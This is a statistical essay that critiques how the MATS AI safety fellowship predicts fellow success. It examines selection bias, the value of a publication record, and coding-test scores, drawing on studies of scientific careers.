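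Held-out testing is more direct. An analyst fits the formula to some fellows and then uses it to predict the ratings of the others. With 55 fellows, one could split them into five groups of 11 and predict each group's ratings with a formula fitted to the other 44. A better test would be to fit the formula to cohort 8.0 and use it unchanged to predict ratings in cohort 9.0, because a program has to judge new applicants by what it learned from earlier ones. A useless formula will tend to score slightly below zero, meaning that it predicts worse than giving everyone the average rating. MATS reports neither adjusted figures nor held-out tests for these formulas.

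Testing a formula on held-out fellows shows whether it fits noise, but it doesn't correct for range restriction or collider bias, because the held-out fellows were also admitted.

Overlapping signals can also look less useful than they are. Weissman gives the example of predicting people's heights from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Neither shoe would seem to matter much, because either can stand in for the other, but dropping both would ruin the prediction. A fellowship could likewise wrongly discard both a coding test and a reviewer's score for technical skill if it puts them into the same formula.

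### When the corrections fail

According to *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman, 1983), Thorndike's formula requires that the relationship between signal and outcome be a straight line with equal scatter along its length, and that the program have selected on that signal alone.

For many signals, a straight-line relationship with later success is doubtful. Coding skill might matter a great deal until a fellow can run experiments without help, and very little after that. Data from admitted people would then show a nearly flat line, and the formula would extend that line to rejected applicants who could barely program. The formula is also only approximate for rank correlations like those from MATS.

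Practically no fellowship meets the requirement to select on one signal alone. A correction can still work if the program recorded the combined score it selected on. Sackett and colleagues studied 1,787 students who had passed the admissions tests for medical and dental school in Belgium, as about 30% of candidates did. Among these students, scores on the science test and the cognitive ability test correlated at only 0.13, which is oddly low for two tests of this kind. A correction that used the combined admissions score raised the correlation to 0.46. Thorndike's formula, which doesn't account for how the school combined the tests, raised it only to 0.16.

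Corrections can matter as much for predicting performance. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, studied a Hamburg medical school that admitted 207 of 714 applicants based on a science test and school grades. Among the admitted students, science test scores correlated at 0.39 with exam results. The correlation rose to 0.41 after correcting for the trade-off between test and grades, and to 0.59 after also correcting for range restriction.

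Huber and colleagues write that they know of no correction for this kind of trade-off, but the Belgian and German cases suggest that one exists when the scores are recorded. In the worked example, an analyst with both scores for enough fellows could fit a formula that includes both and recover the true weights of 0.3 and 0.6. But with 60 fellows, the interval for coding would run from about −0.05 to 0.65, nearly twice as wide as with 60 applicants admitted at random. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same problem in their simulations of 1,000 applicants, where the typical error of their better methods was about 0.04 when the school admitted 30% and about 0.10 when it admitted 10%.

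Selection is harder to correct for when it depends on something nobody recorded. At MATS, for example, a mentor's impression from an interview may have counted for more than any score. A method called Case IV corrects for selection on an unmeasured quality, but *Revisiting Case IV* explains that it depends on the untestable assumption that this quality has no link with performance beyond what the measured signal already captures. This assumption is especially implausible when the mentors who choose the fellows also rate them.

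Corrections for range restriction can also be too large. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reexamined decades of hiring research and found that earlier reviews had systematically overcorrected. The selection methods were still useful, but their correlations with job performance were considerably lower than people had thought. A fellowship could make the same mistake if it multiplies its disappointing correlations by a correction factor taken from elsewhere.

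Applicants also select themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that people who expect to fail a well-known test may never apply, and that those who do apply prepare for it. Most applicants can then already do what the test measures. Correcting the fellows' data for admissions selection recovers the correlation among applicants, which may still be lower than the correlation among everyone who might have applied.

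Following up the rejected applicants does not by itself solve this problem, because they never had the program's training. Suppose a program picks 100 of 1,000 applicants using a score that has no predictive value, and that 20% of people publish a paper within two years without the fellowship, while 50% do with it. Then 50 of the 100 high scorers publish, compared with 180 of the 900 low scorers. High scorers are two and a half times as likely to publish, so the score seems to predict success, although the fellowship caused the whole difference. Some rejected applicants will also have joined another fellowship, which can narrow the gap.

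It is safer to observe people the program would normally turn away. The Swedish researchers let learners who had failed the theory part of the driving test take the practical part anyway, so they could measure the true correlation between the two. For graduate admissions, Weissman proposed randomly assigning physics departments to use or ignore the GRE for a year, then switching them. A fellowship could give some of its places by lottery to applicants just below its usual bar. Those fellows would probably be a little weaker, and 20 of them in a single cohort would be too few to settle much, so the lottery would have to run for several years.

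## Prior publications and research experience

MATS gives an applicant's earlier research a lot of weight. In cohort 10.0, half of the composite application score came from a grade for research skills, which MATS multiplied by 1, 0.85 or 0.6 depending on how close the applicant's earlier work was to the streams they applied to. MATS has some evidence on whether earlier research predicts later papers. Studies in other sciences have followed researchers for much longer, in some cases for ten years after their degrees.

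### Predicting which fellows publish

For each cohort from 6.0 to 9.0, MATS fitted a formula that uses application data to predict which fellows have at least one publication. The formula used the applicant's coding-test score, highest degree, and number of background topics known at each of three levels. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it also used the central review scores.

| Cohort | Fellows in the model | With a publication | AUC | 95% interval | AUC expected from useless signals |
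|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.75 |

MATS measured the AUCs on the same fellows whose data were used to develop the formulas. Even useless signals score well above 0.5 when tested this way, so respectable-looking AUCs with intervals entirely above 0.5 don't show that the signals are useful.

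The last column estimates how far above. Cohort 7.0 seems to have had five signals for 26 fellows, so useless signals would give an average R² of 5/25, or 0.2. If the formula's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, the distance D between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, satisfies

D² = R²/(1 − R²) × n(n − 2)/(n₁n₂) = 0.25 × (26 × 24)/(18 × 8) = 1.08,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of fellows with and without a publication. D is then 1.04. The AUC is the share of a bell curve that lies below D/√2, which is 0.77. MATS reported 0.76.

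The other rows assume four signals in cohort 6.0 and nine in 8.0 and 9.0. With nine signals, noise alone should produce a higher AUC than the one reported for 8.0, so MATS probably used fewer signals there or a fitting method that keeps the weights small. In that case the last column is somewhat too high. Even so, the four AUCs are about what one would expect if nothing in the application predicted publication. They don't show that nothing does, because samples this small could easily miss a real relationship. MATS warns that the AUCs are likely optimistic and would be lower on held-out fellows.

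MATS describes the samples as roughly 50 to 80 people, but none of the four falls in that range. Their sizes match the numbers of fellows whose latest phase was the main program, so the models apparently leave out everyone who went on to the extension. That leaves only 21 of the 96 fellows in cohort 8.0. The excluded fellows were more likely to publish, so the samples don't represent fellows as a whole.

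The reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed more to the formula than any other signal in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Past papers plausibly predict future ones, and agreement between two cohorts is stronger evidence than a result from one. But one cohort supplied 21 people and the other had only 13 with a publication, so a few different outcomes could have made another signal the largest contributor.

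### When does a paper count as later?

A fellow counts as a success if MATS's tracker lists at least one publication. MATS gives no start date for the papers it tracks, so some may come from work that fellows began before the program. An applicant with a paper under review would get a high score for publication record and could then count as a success when that paper came out, although most of the work was done before they applied.

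A made-up cohort of 87 fellows shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30 arrive with a good publication record and 57 without one, and 10% of each group publish new work within six months, so the record doesn't predict new work. Suppose also that a fifth of the 30 have an older paper that comes out in the same period. Their chance of having at least one tracked paper is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, against 10% for the others. About 14 fellows would have a tracked paper, close to the real figure for cohort 9.0, and the record would predict who has one with an AUC of 0.65.

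Cohort 9.0 is the most vulnerable to this problem because its fellows had only about six months to publish. Papers begun during the program are less of a concern because they are part of what a fellowship is meant to produce. They do, however, reflect the project and mentor more than a paper written two years later would. MATS could solve most of the problem by recording when each project started and excluding any that predate the program.

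### What other sciences found over longer periods

Researchers who study scientific careers have usually been more careful about dates. Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*, looked up 363 people who had earned biomedical PhDs at one Colorado campus between 2000 and 2015. Forty had become faculty members at universities that grant PhDs. These 40 had averaged 2.25 first-author papers from their doctoral years, compared with 1.63 for everyone else. (In biomedicine the first author has usually done most of the work.)

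After adjusting for sex and time since graduation, each additional first-author paper multiplied the odds of a faculty post by 1.64 (interval 1.22 to 2.20). For someone with a 10% chance, one more such paper would raise it to about 15%. Papers on which the student was not first author made no detectable difference.

This relationship is real, but it's a poor basis for picking individuals. A formula using sex, time since graduation and first-author papers identified 30 of the 40 future faculty members. It also flagged about 87 people who did not get a faculty job, so only 26% of its picks were right. Leaving out the papers lowered that figure only to 23%. About 96% of the people the formula rejected did not become faculty, compared with 89% of the whole group. Tregellas and colleagues suggest that first-author papers may be necessary for a faculty job but not enough to get one, though the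 formula would have rejected a quarter of the people who did.

Faculty jobs, like other outcomes decided by committees, are also a flawed measure of research success. Hiring committees read publication lists, so papers would predict hiring even if they had nothing to do with later research. Output after the degree at least partly avoids this problem.

*Predicting Publication Success for Biologists* (Laurance, Useche and colleagues, 2013) counted the refereed papers that 182 academic biologists and environmental scientists on four continents published in the ten years after their PhDs. The totals ranged from 0 to 87. The number of papers a person had by the end of the PhD was the best single predictor, but it accounted for only 8.4% of the deviance, a measure similar to variation that suits uneven counts. The best formula, which also used the researcher's native language, had an R² of 0.14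 when tested on people whose data had not been used to fit it, and its predictions were off by 88% on average.

Laurance and colleagues' forecast improved a great deal when they included papers from the first three years after the PhD. Papers up to that point accounted for 29% of the variation in output over the following seven years. Part of the improvement arises because the forecast period starts immediately after the publication record ends, so papers already in preparation count toward later output. But the three extra years also give people time to show what they can do away from their doctoral supervisor.

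A larger study found somewhat stronger relationships. Munkácsy, Herman and Győrffy (2022), in *Comparison of scientometric achievements at PhD and scientific output ten years later*, compared the records of 4,790 Hungarian researchers before and after their doctorates, and kept the early papers out of the later measures. They counted only papers in leading journals on which the researcher was first, last or corresponding author. The correlation between papers in the five years before the PhD and papers published five to ten years after it was positive in every field:

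| Field | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.54 |
| Engineering | 0.44 |
| Physics | 0.39 |
| Biology | 0.27 |
| Medicine | 0.23 |
| Language and literature | 0.21 |

These correlations are higher than one might expect, given that the average researcher had published only about half a paper of this kind before the PhD. Empirical AI safety research is probably closer to mathematics and engineering than to medicine, which is mildly encouraging for fellowships. But both the Hungarian study and the one on biologists mostly miss people who published early and then left research. Laurance and colleagues included only people with established academic positions, and the Hungarian database consists largely of people with university posts, grant applications or academy honors.

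Most fellowship applicants are at an earlier stage than any of these PhD graduates. The closest comparison may be *Publication in a medical student journal predicts short- and long-term academic success*, which matched 49 medical students who had published in a student journal with 98 who had not. After adjusting for later degrees and faculty posts, the students who had published had 2.64 times the odds of publishing after graduation (confidence interval 1.23 to 5.68), so the true advantage could be slight or very large. Student journals are fairly easy to publish in, so the result suggests that even a modest first publication may be informative, though it may just identify students who already wanted to do research.

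### Recent papers and staying in academia

The biggest study in this area also suggests that recent work is a useful signal. *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024) combined publication records with online CVs to trace 45,572 careers that included a postdoc, a temporary research job after the PhD. Afterward, 41% of these people left academia. Those whose publication rate rose between the PhD and the postdoc were more likely to stay.

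Duan and colleagues also looked at hit papers, meaning those in the top 5% of their field by citations in a given year. *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025) reports that a hit during the postdoc raised the chance of a faculty position from below 60% to above 65%. This held even for people who already had a hit from their PhD. *Postdoc publications 'more important for career than PhD success'* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that PhD hits did not have the same effect.

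The difference is modest, although the preprint by Duan and colleagues gives it an effect size (the gap between two groups in standard deviations) of more than 12, which would mean the groups had almost no overlap. A gap of 5 to 10 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome is an effect size of 0.1 or 0.2.

Among the people who stayed in academia, the advantage of a recent hit disappeared. Duan and colleagues measured the citations of papers published two to four years into a faculty job. Researchers with a hit from only one of the two periods did about equally well whichever period it came from, while those with hits from both did better. One reason for the contrast may be that some postdocs decide to leave academia first and stop writing papers as a result, in which case a weak recent record would be an early sign of leaving rather than a cause.

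Leaving academia is a strange definition of failure for an AI safety fellowship, because many fellows hope to join a company or an independent institute. Duan and colleagues would count all who did so as having left.

Some studies find that records predict careers, but Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) found otherwise for programs that combine a medical degree with a PhD. Using national survey data on 4,659 people, they fitted their formulas to 70% of them and tested the formulas on the other 30%, a check the MATS models lack. They report that applicant data did not predict whether graduates ended up in workplaces the researchers classed as favorable. In a more detailed dataset from two of the programs, even publications during the PhD did not predict this.

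This may conflict less with the Colorado results than it seems to. Brass and colleagues treated an AUC of 0.70 as the minimum for acceptable prediction. Tregellas and colleagues found a gap of 0.55 standard deviations in first-author papers between faculty and others, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65. A signal like that would fall below the 0.70 minimum but still be useful, especially in combination with others. Both groups had also been through competitive admissions, which would weaken any relationship.

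### The h-index formula

Some researchers have tried to turn a publication record into an explicit forecast. The best-known attempt came from Acuna, Allesina and Kording in 2012 and aimed to predict a scientist's h-index. A researcher has an h-index of 6 if six of their papers have at least six citations each but seven do not have at least seven. Ball, in *Can scientists' success be reduced to a formula*, gives the equation for one year ahead. With a misprint corrected, it is

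next year's h = 0.76 + 0.37√n + 0.97h − 0.07y + 0.02j + 0.03q,

where h is the current h-index, n the number of papers, y the years since the first one, j the number of different journals, and q the number of papers in the most prestigious journals.

Take a neuroscientist with an h-index of 6, 16 papers in eight journals, one of them a top journal, and six years since the first paper. The forecast is

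0.76 + 1.48 + 5.82 − 0.42 + 0.16 + 0.03 = 7.83.

Almost three quarters of the formula's total is the current h-index carried forward. Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) explains that the formula was meant for researchers at the assistant professor level, five to 15 years after their first paper. It also says that the number and variety of papers matter more in longer-range forecasts. The Transmitter's *Crystal ball* adds that the scientists whose records were used to build the formula all had at least four papers with at least four citations each. Few fellowship applicants would meet that threshold.

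Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* that most of the formula's apparent accuracy comes from the fact that an h-index can never go down. When they applied the formula to prominent physicists and biologists, it had an R² of about 0.75 even fifteen years ahead. But a scientist's future h-index includes everything they have already achieved, so the high R² largely reflects past work.

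Their argument can be made exact. Suppose a scientist's h-index rises each year by a random amount that has nothing to do with earlier years. Nobody could predict these gains. But after t years the h-index is the sum of t gains, and a further d years later it is the sum of t + d gains, of which t are the same ones. The correlation between the two totals is therefore

√(t/(t + d)),

and R² is t/(t + d). Five years into a career, a five-year forecast would have an R² of 0.5. Fifteen years in, it would have 0.75. One year in, it would have only 0.17. The formula would seem to work best for older scientists even though it predicted nothing about anyone.

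Penner and colleagues then checked this with invented careers. They gave each imaginary physicist yearly gains drawn at random from real ones, so that no career was more promising than any other. A simple forecast from the current h-index got an even higher R² than the full formula had on real scientists. The forecasts also still looked accurate after the team randomly reassigned each year's papers among the researchers, keeping only the number each person had published.

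When they predicted only the increase in the h-index, accuracy dropped sharply. It was even lower for young scientists, and lowest for people one year after their first paper. Even that increase partly reflects new citations to old papers. Mazloumian (2012), in *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, found that citations to a scientist's existing papers are easy to forecast, while citations to future papers are "hardly predictable". Penner and colleagues did find a low correlation between citations of early papers and later ones, but their clearest results come from scientists who had already become famous.

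An admissions committee needs to predict work that applicants haven't done yet, which is harder than predicting a total that includes their past work. MATS's tracker may also mix past and later work to a small degree. If it includes papers that predate the program, it partly measures what participants had already done.

### How much one paper reveals

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation for why future work is so hard to predict, even if some scientists really are much better than others. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any one in between. Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper fairly early, but only because they publish the most papers then.

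To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues proposed that each paper's impact, measured by citations after ten years, is a product:

impact = Q × p.

Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's impact as the product of two factors, Q and p. Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career. The other factor, p, is the luck of the project, which every scientist draws from the same distribution. A great paper needs both a high Q and a lucky draw. On a logarithmic scale, they estimated a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q.

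If we look at one paper, Q therefore accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in its impact. Averaging over n papers divides the luck by n, so the share rises to

0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/n).

Suppose one applicant has a typical Q and another has a Q one standard deviation higher, so the second gets 58% more citations on equally promising projects. The last column shows how often the second applicant will have the better average record.

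| Papers per applicant | Share of variation due to Q | Stronger applicant has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% |
| 5 | 53% | 77% |
| 10 | 69% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 93% |

With one paper each, the weaker applicant looks better more than a third of the time.

A single highly cited paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability than people tend to assume. The typical paper in this model gets about six citations in ten years. Suppose an applicant's only paper gets 60. The natural log of its citation count is 2.24 above the average, and the best estimate attributes 18% of that difference to the applicant. Their Q is therefore probably about 1.5 times the typical value, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 3.4 times. Even with nearly ten times the usual citations, there is a real possibility that the applicant is below average. An admissions committee also would not have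 the ten years of citations that this calculation needs, and often has only a preprint that is a few months old.

Counting papers is a poor substitute for measuring their impact. People who publish more over their whole career tend to have a higher Q, but the correlation is only about 0.34 (again in logarithms), calculated from the variances and covariance that Sinatra and colleagues report.

Sinatra and colleagues put the error in estimating Q at under 10% after 20 papers, but a simple calculation with their variances gives about 20%. Both figures are for 20 papers, far more than a fellowship applicant is likely to have.

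One paper may be more informative in admissions than the table suggests. Everyone in the main analysis had kept publishing for two decades, and people with a low Q had probably dropped out, which would restrict the range of Q. If the variance of Q were twice as large among applicants (0.42), one paper would explain 31% of it instead of 18%.

The model may also be too simple. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q explains the differences between scientists but not how a person's impact changes over time. If scientists go through temporary periods of unusually good work, a strong recent record could reflect a streak that will end. Sinatra and colleagues do have some evidence that Q is stable. They estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 scientists' publication records, and for 95% of the scientists the two estimates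 differed by no more than chance would produce.

### Why early papers go with later ones

Nobody knows what Q is. Sinatra and colleagues call it an ability, but they say it is unknown how Q depends on education, institution and other circumstances. The same uncertainty affects every study here. People who publish early may be better at research, they may have had better supervisors, or their first success may have brought them jobs and money that made the next one easier.

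Ability has the most direct support. A scientist's Q stays stable over decades, as one would expect of a personal trait, and Sinatra and colleagues found that removing any single collaborator from the scientist's record changed it little. The Colorado results also fit. Students in well-run labs often get a place on other people's papers, so if only the lab mattered, those papers should predict a career as well as first-author papers do, but they had no predictive value. This isn't conclusive, because hiring committees may ignore papers on which the applicant isn't first author.

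But a stable advantage can also come from a scientist's circumstances. Someone who trains in a famous lab and then moves to a rich university will have good resources throughout a career. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which scientists copy citations from one another's reference lists can also reproduce the pattern behind Q. With such copying, a paper that happens to get noticed will go on being cited, whatever its quality. Statistical studies of misprints suggest that about 80% of citations are copied in this way.

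Supervisors matter as well. Youyou and Feng cite earlier research in which a mentor's success and experience were associated with the mentee's later career, more strongly for postdoc mentors than for PhD mentors. Laurance and colleagues suggest that differences between individual mentors may matter more than the university's reputation. When a student has only one or two papers, their contribution is particularly hard to separate from their supervisor's, because a good supervisor may have supplied the question, the method and half of the writing.

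The third explanation came up in a dispute over the study of biologists. A critic, who describes the exchange in *Update on Laurance et al.'s predicting publication success is fundamentally flawed maybe* (2014), complained that Laurance and colleagues had not accounted for where people worked or how much time they had for research. A biologist at a research university will publish more than an equally able one who mostly teaches undergraduates. Laurance and colleagues replied that productive scientists are better at getting research jobs, so the type of job is a consequence of early papers.

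Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. If the aim is only to forecast who will publish, adjusting for the job would be a mistake, since early papers lead to later ones partly by helping people get good jobs. But if the aim is to identify who is good at research, failing to adjust for the job is a serious problem. Suppose a university gave its one research post to whichever of two equally able graduates had the luckier first paper. Ten years later, the graduate who got the post would have many more papers, and early publication would look like a sign of talent.

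A fellowship has particular reason to care whether early papers reflect ability or opportunity, because it provides some of that opportunity itself. Suppose an applicant with two papers has a 60% chance of publishing safety research within two years without the fellowship and 70% with it. Another applicant, from a university where nobody works on the subject, has a 20% chance without it and 50% with it. A program that judges itself by how many fellows publish will choose the first applicant, even though the second would gain three times as much, 30 percentage points rather than 10. If early papers mostly reflect ability, cases like this are rare and a program can safely favor applicants with papers. If they mostly reflect supervisors and luck, a program that favors those applicants will keep helping people who have already had help.

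We can't tell from the available studies how common such cases are. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a place or grant with those who narrowly missed one would help. The two groups should be about equally able, so any later gap between them would show how much early success itself contributes to later success.

### When papers become easier to produce

The long-term studies all cover people who wrote their early papers before AI could do much of the work. A paper on a résumé probably means less now than it did in 2023. It used to show that a person could spend months on a problem, get experiments to work and write up the results. An applicant can now hand much of this to an AI system, and a publication list doesn't show how much they handed over.

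Differences in how freely applicants use AI to produce papers could make the number of papers a weaker predictor of later research quality. Suppose the correlation between paper count and quality is 0.3. If these differences are unrelated to quality and double the variance of the count, the correlation falls to 0.3/√2, or about 0.21.

This assumes that skill with AI is irrelevant to research, which is hard to believe. A fellow who can get good results from AI tools will also have those tools during the program, and may well get more done. The count of earlier papers might then still predict the count of later ones just as well, or better. But both counts would be weaker measures of research quality, and a program that checked its admissions signals only against publication counts would not notice.

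Publication measures were already becoming less informative before this. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* tested how well the h-index predicted scientific awards five years later. The average rank correlation fell from 0.32 in 2004 to 0.24 in 2014. For a version that divides the credit for each paper among its authors, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.33. Dividing credit reduces the distortion from long author lists, but it doesn't help when a single author has an AI system write several thin papers.

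The publication-record score that MATS used in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 is a reviewer's judgment rather than a count of papers. This is an advantage because a reviewer with time to read the papers can give more credit to one careful first-author paper than to five slight ones. To find out whether that judgment is worth the effort, MATS could test whether the score predicts fellows' research after admission better than a plain count does, using only fellows whose data was not used to develop the formula and only research they began after admission.

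## Coding tests

Timed coding tests make applicants easier to compare than publication lists do, because every applicant does the same work without co-authors. Applicants to MATS cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 all took the same CodeSignal test. High scorers were more likely to be admitted, but MATS found that mentors did not rate them any better afterward.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission (95% interval) | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor rating (95% interval) |
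|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78) | 57 | −0.11 (−0.36 to 0.16) |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.76) | 70 | −0.18 (−0.40 to 0.05) |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.82) | 71 | 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) |

The intervals in the last column use the standard approximation for ordinary correlations and are not from MATS. Weighting the three cohorts by size gives a correlation of −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Even at the top of that range, coding scores would account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

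The test's ability to predict admission is less impressive than it looks, because mentors could see the scores. In the summer 2024 round, some mentors emailed applicants to ask for their scores, and *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes sending in one from a job application to Anthropic. MATS also gave a 0 to anyone flagged for cheating, which makes the test look better at separating admitted from rejected applicants. The effect is probably small. If a tenth of the rejected applicants in cohort 8.0 had a 0 for this reason, leaving them out would lower the AUC from 0.70 to 0.67.

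MATS replaced the test with a custom version in cohort 10.0. MATS reports that among 676 applicants who reached stream review, the new score had an AUC of only 0.61 (interval 0.55 to 0.66) for predicting which ones a stream would rank.

### Strong coders and the mission

The correlations with the four parts of the mentor rating vary more than the overall figures suggest. The last column again combines the cohorts, weighted by size.

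| Dimension | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | Combined (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.03 (−0.17 to 0.11) |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 (−0.21 to 0.07) |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | 0.05 | −0.15 (−0.29 to −0.01) |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 (−0.38 to −0.11) |

MATS calls these correlations "small and inconsistent across cohorts". That description fits most of the table, but the correlation with mission alignment is negative every time. Chance alone would produce a combined figure that far from zero less than once in a thousand tries. The four rows are not independent findings, since MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that the dimensions overlap heavily, but this overlap can't explain why mission alignment differs from the rest.

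Collider bias could explain this result if streams admitted some people mainly for their coding and others mainly for their commitment. Alternatively, strong programmers who apply may care less about AI risk. MATS could test this, because reviewers scored the motivation of applicants to cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. If coding scores and motivation are unrelated across all applicants in those cohorts, selection is the likely cause.

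Even then, the pattern would be true of the fellows. A program has a fixed number of places, so if it gives coding more weight, it will admit fellows with less of some other strength.

### Why the test might fail to predict ratings

The test may measure little of what researchers need. If so, Huber and colleagues' argument implies that the correlation among fellows should be negative rather than zero.

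A simple model shows how negative. Suppose streams admit the applicants who make the best overall impression, and that coding contributes to the impression. Across the whole pool, let r be the correlation between coding scores and the ratings people would get as fellows, c the correlation between coding scores and the impression, and q the correlation between the impression and those ratings. Let k be the share of the variance in impressions that disappears when only the admitted people remain. If everything follows a bell curve, the correlation between coding scores and ratings among fellows is

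(r − c × q × k) / √((1 − c² × k) × (1 − q² × k)).

In cohort 8.0, 72 of 894 applicants got in, which makes k 0.84. The AUC of 0.70 implies that c was about 0.36. If q is 0.5, a useless test would have a correlation of −0.15/0.84, or −0.18, with ratings, which is the correlation MATS found.

Cohort 9.0 doesn't fit as well. Admission followed coding scores more closely in this cohort (c was about 0.54), so a useless test should have produced a lower figure, −0.28. The actual figure was 0.02, and the difference is hard to explain by chance. But if q is only 0.3, the expected figure is −0.16, and chance could easily explain the difference. The data are therefore some evidence that the test is not useless, but they don't rule it out.

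Another possibility is that selection hides a real relationship. Plain range restriction can't do much of the hiding here, because in this model the fellows' coding scores are still about 90% as spread out as the applicants'. The trade-off between coding and other strengths matters more. Running the formula backward on all three cohorts gives the correlation in the pool that would best explain the results:

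| If the streams' impression correlates with ratings at | The coding test's correlation in the pool is about | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.10 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.29 |

Nobody knows which row is right, though 0.7 would mean that streams are remarkably good judges. Selection could be hiding a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one. If the test had a correlation of 0.33 in the pool and q were 0.5, the fellows' data should have shown a correlation of about 0.18, but those data rule that out. MATS also found that the coding score had a small or negative weight in formulas that included other signals. Including those signals should have removed part of the trade-off, but the formulas could not include what mentors learned in interviews.

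The last explanation is that coding skill matters only until a fellow can run experiments without help. If so, fellows below that threshold would struggle, and coding test scores would not predict success among those above it.

The data can't rule out a threshold, but they suggest it would be fairly low. By the same model, about a quarter of the fellows in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 and about a sixth in cohort 9.0 had scored below the typical applicant. If good work required at least average coding skill, these fellows should have raised the correlation, unless their other strengths compensated. Comparing the lowest-scoring fellows' ratings with everyone else's would test this better than any correlation, and MATS has the data to do it.

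### Should MATS drop the test?

MATS lists the pattern among its most robust findings and recommends that the autumn 2026 round "drop or de-emphasize" the test. The evidence for giving the test less weight is much stronger than the evidence for dropping it.

The same result in three cohorts is unlikely to be chance, but repetition doesn't correct for selection, since streams chose the people in all three cohorts in similar ways. Still, a signal whose correlation in the pool is probably around 0.1 should not be closely tied to who gets in. Coding scores were closely tied to admission in cohort 9.0, although some of that link may come from other qualities that good programmers tend to have. Advancing people for very high coding scores, as MATS did in cohort 10.0, is the hardest use to justify, because none of the three explanations gives much reason to expect people with exceptional scores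 to do exceptionally well as fellows.

Dropping the test altogether would require evidence about weak programmers, few of whom become fellows. A low pass mark is still defensible for empirical projects, particularly if the test takes applicants little time. Publication data do not help much here, because the formulas in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which included the coding score, did about as well as useless signals would.

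One pass mark may not suit every project. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* compared how streams in cohort 10.0 responded to a different measure, a software engineering grade that a language model gave each applicant based on their application. Applicants graded one standard deviation higher had 63% higher odds of being ranked by a stream working on AI control and oversight (keeping AI systems in check even if they misbehave). The increase was 15% for streams working on tests of dangerous capabilities and 9% for those working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). These numbers reflect what mentors prefer, which may differ from what their projects need. But if coding skill helps in only some streams, pooling all the streams would understate how well a coding test predicts success in those.

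### An independent engineering exercise

Mentor ratings cover much more than engineering, so a coding test might predict engineering well but not mentor ratings. One way to check this is with the outside work test from cohort 10.0, a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. Its results showed almost no relationship with the application composite. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* also compares them with coding scores for the 87 people who completed the test.

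The coding score had a correlation of 0.15 with later success (interval −0.08 to 0.36). It predicted who would finish in the top half with an AUC of 0.60 (interval 0.48 to 0.73). The language model's grade for software engineering had the same correlation and required no extra time from applicants.

The MATS overview describes this as "no signal", while the analysis calls it modest but in the right direction. With 87 people, only a correlation of about 0.3 or more was likely to show up clearly, and everyone in the sample had already passed several rounds of selection. The result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly useful one. It also concerns the new coding test, so it can't confirm or refute the findings from the earlier cohorts.

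Even so, a correlation of 0.15 is low for two measures of programming. A short test under time pressure and five hours of engineering may require different skills. A higher correlation would still not have shown that either test predicts good research, which is what matters for fellowships.

### Predicting programmers' performance

In the 1960s, IBM introduced an aptitude test for programmers that was closer to an IQ test than a test of programming, with number series and arithmetic problems. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reports disagreement over whether such tests predicted job performance. In *Predictive Validation of a Computer Programmer Selection Test*, Duvall (1981) found no significant relationship between scores on a programmer aptitude test and supervisors' ratings of 32 programmers at a tax-processing company. But with so few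 people, Duvall would probably have missed any correlation much below 0.5.

Tests that resemble the job have a better record. Alva Labs' *How coding tests are linked to job performance* cites a correlation of 0.33 between work samples and job performance, taken from a review by Sackett and colleagues. Alva Labs sells hiring tests and counts coding tests as work samples, which is generous if the test consists of short set problems. The figure also comes from many occupations, so it only roughly indicates how well a good coding test might predict job performance and isn't evidence about any particular test.

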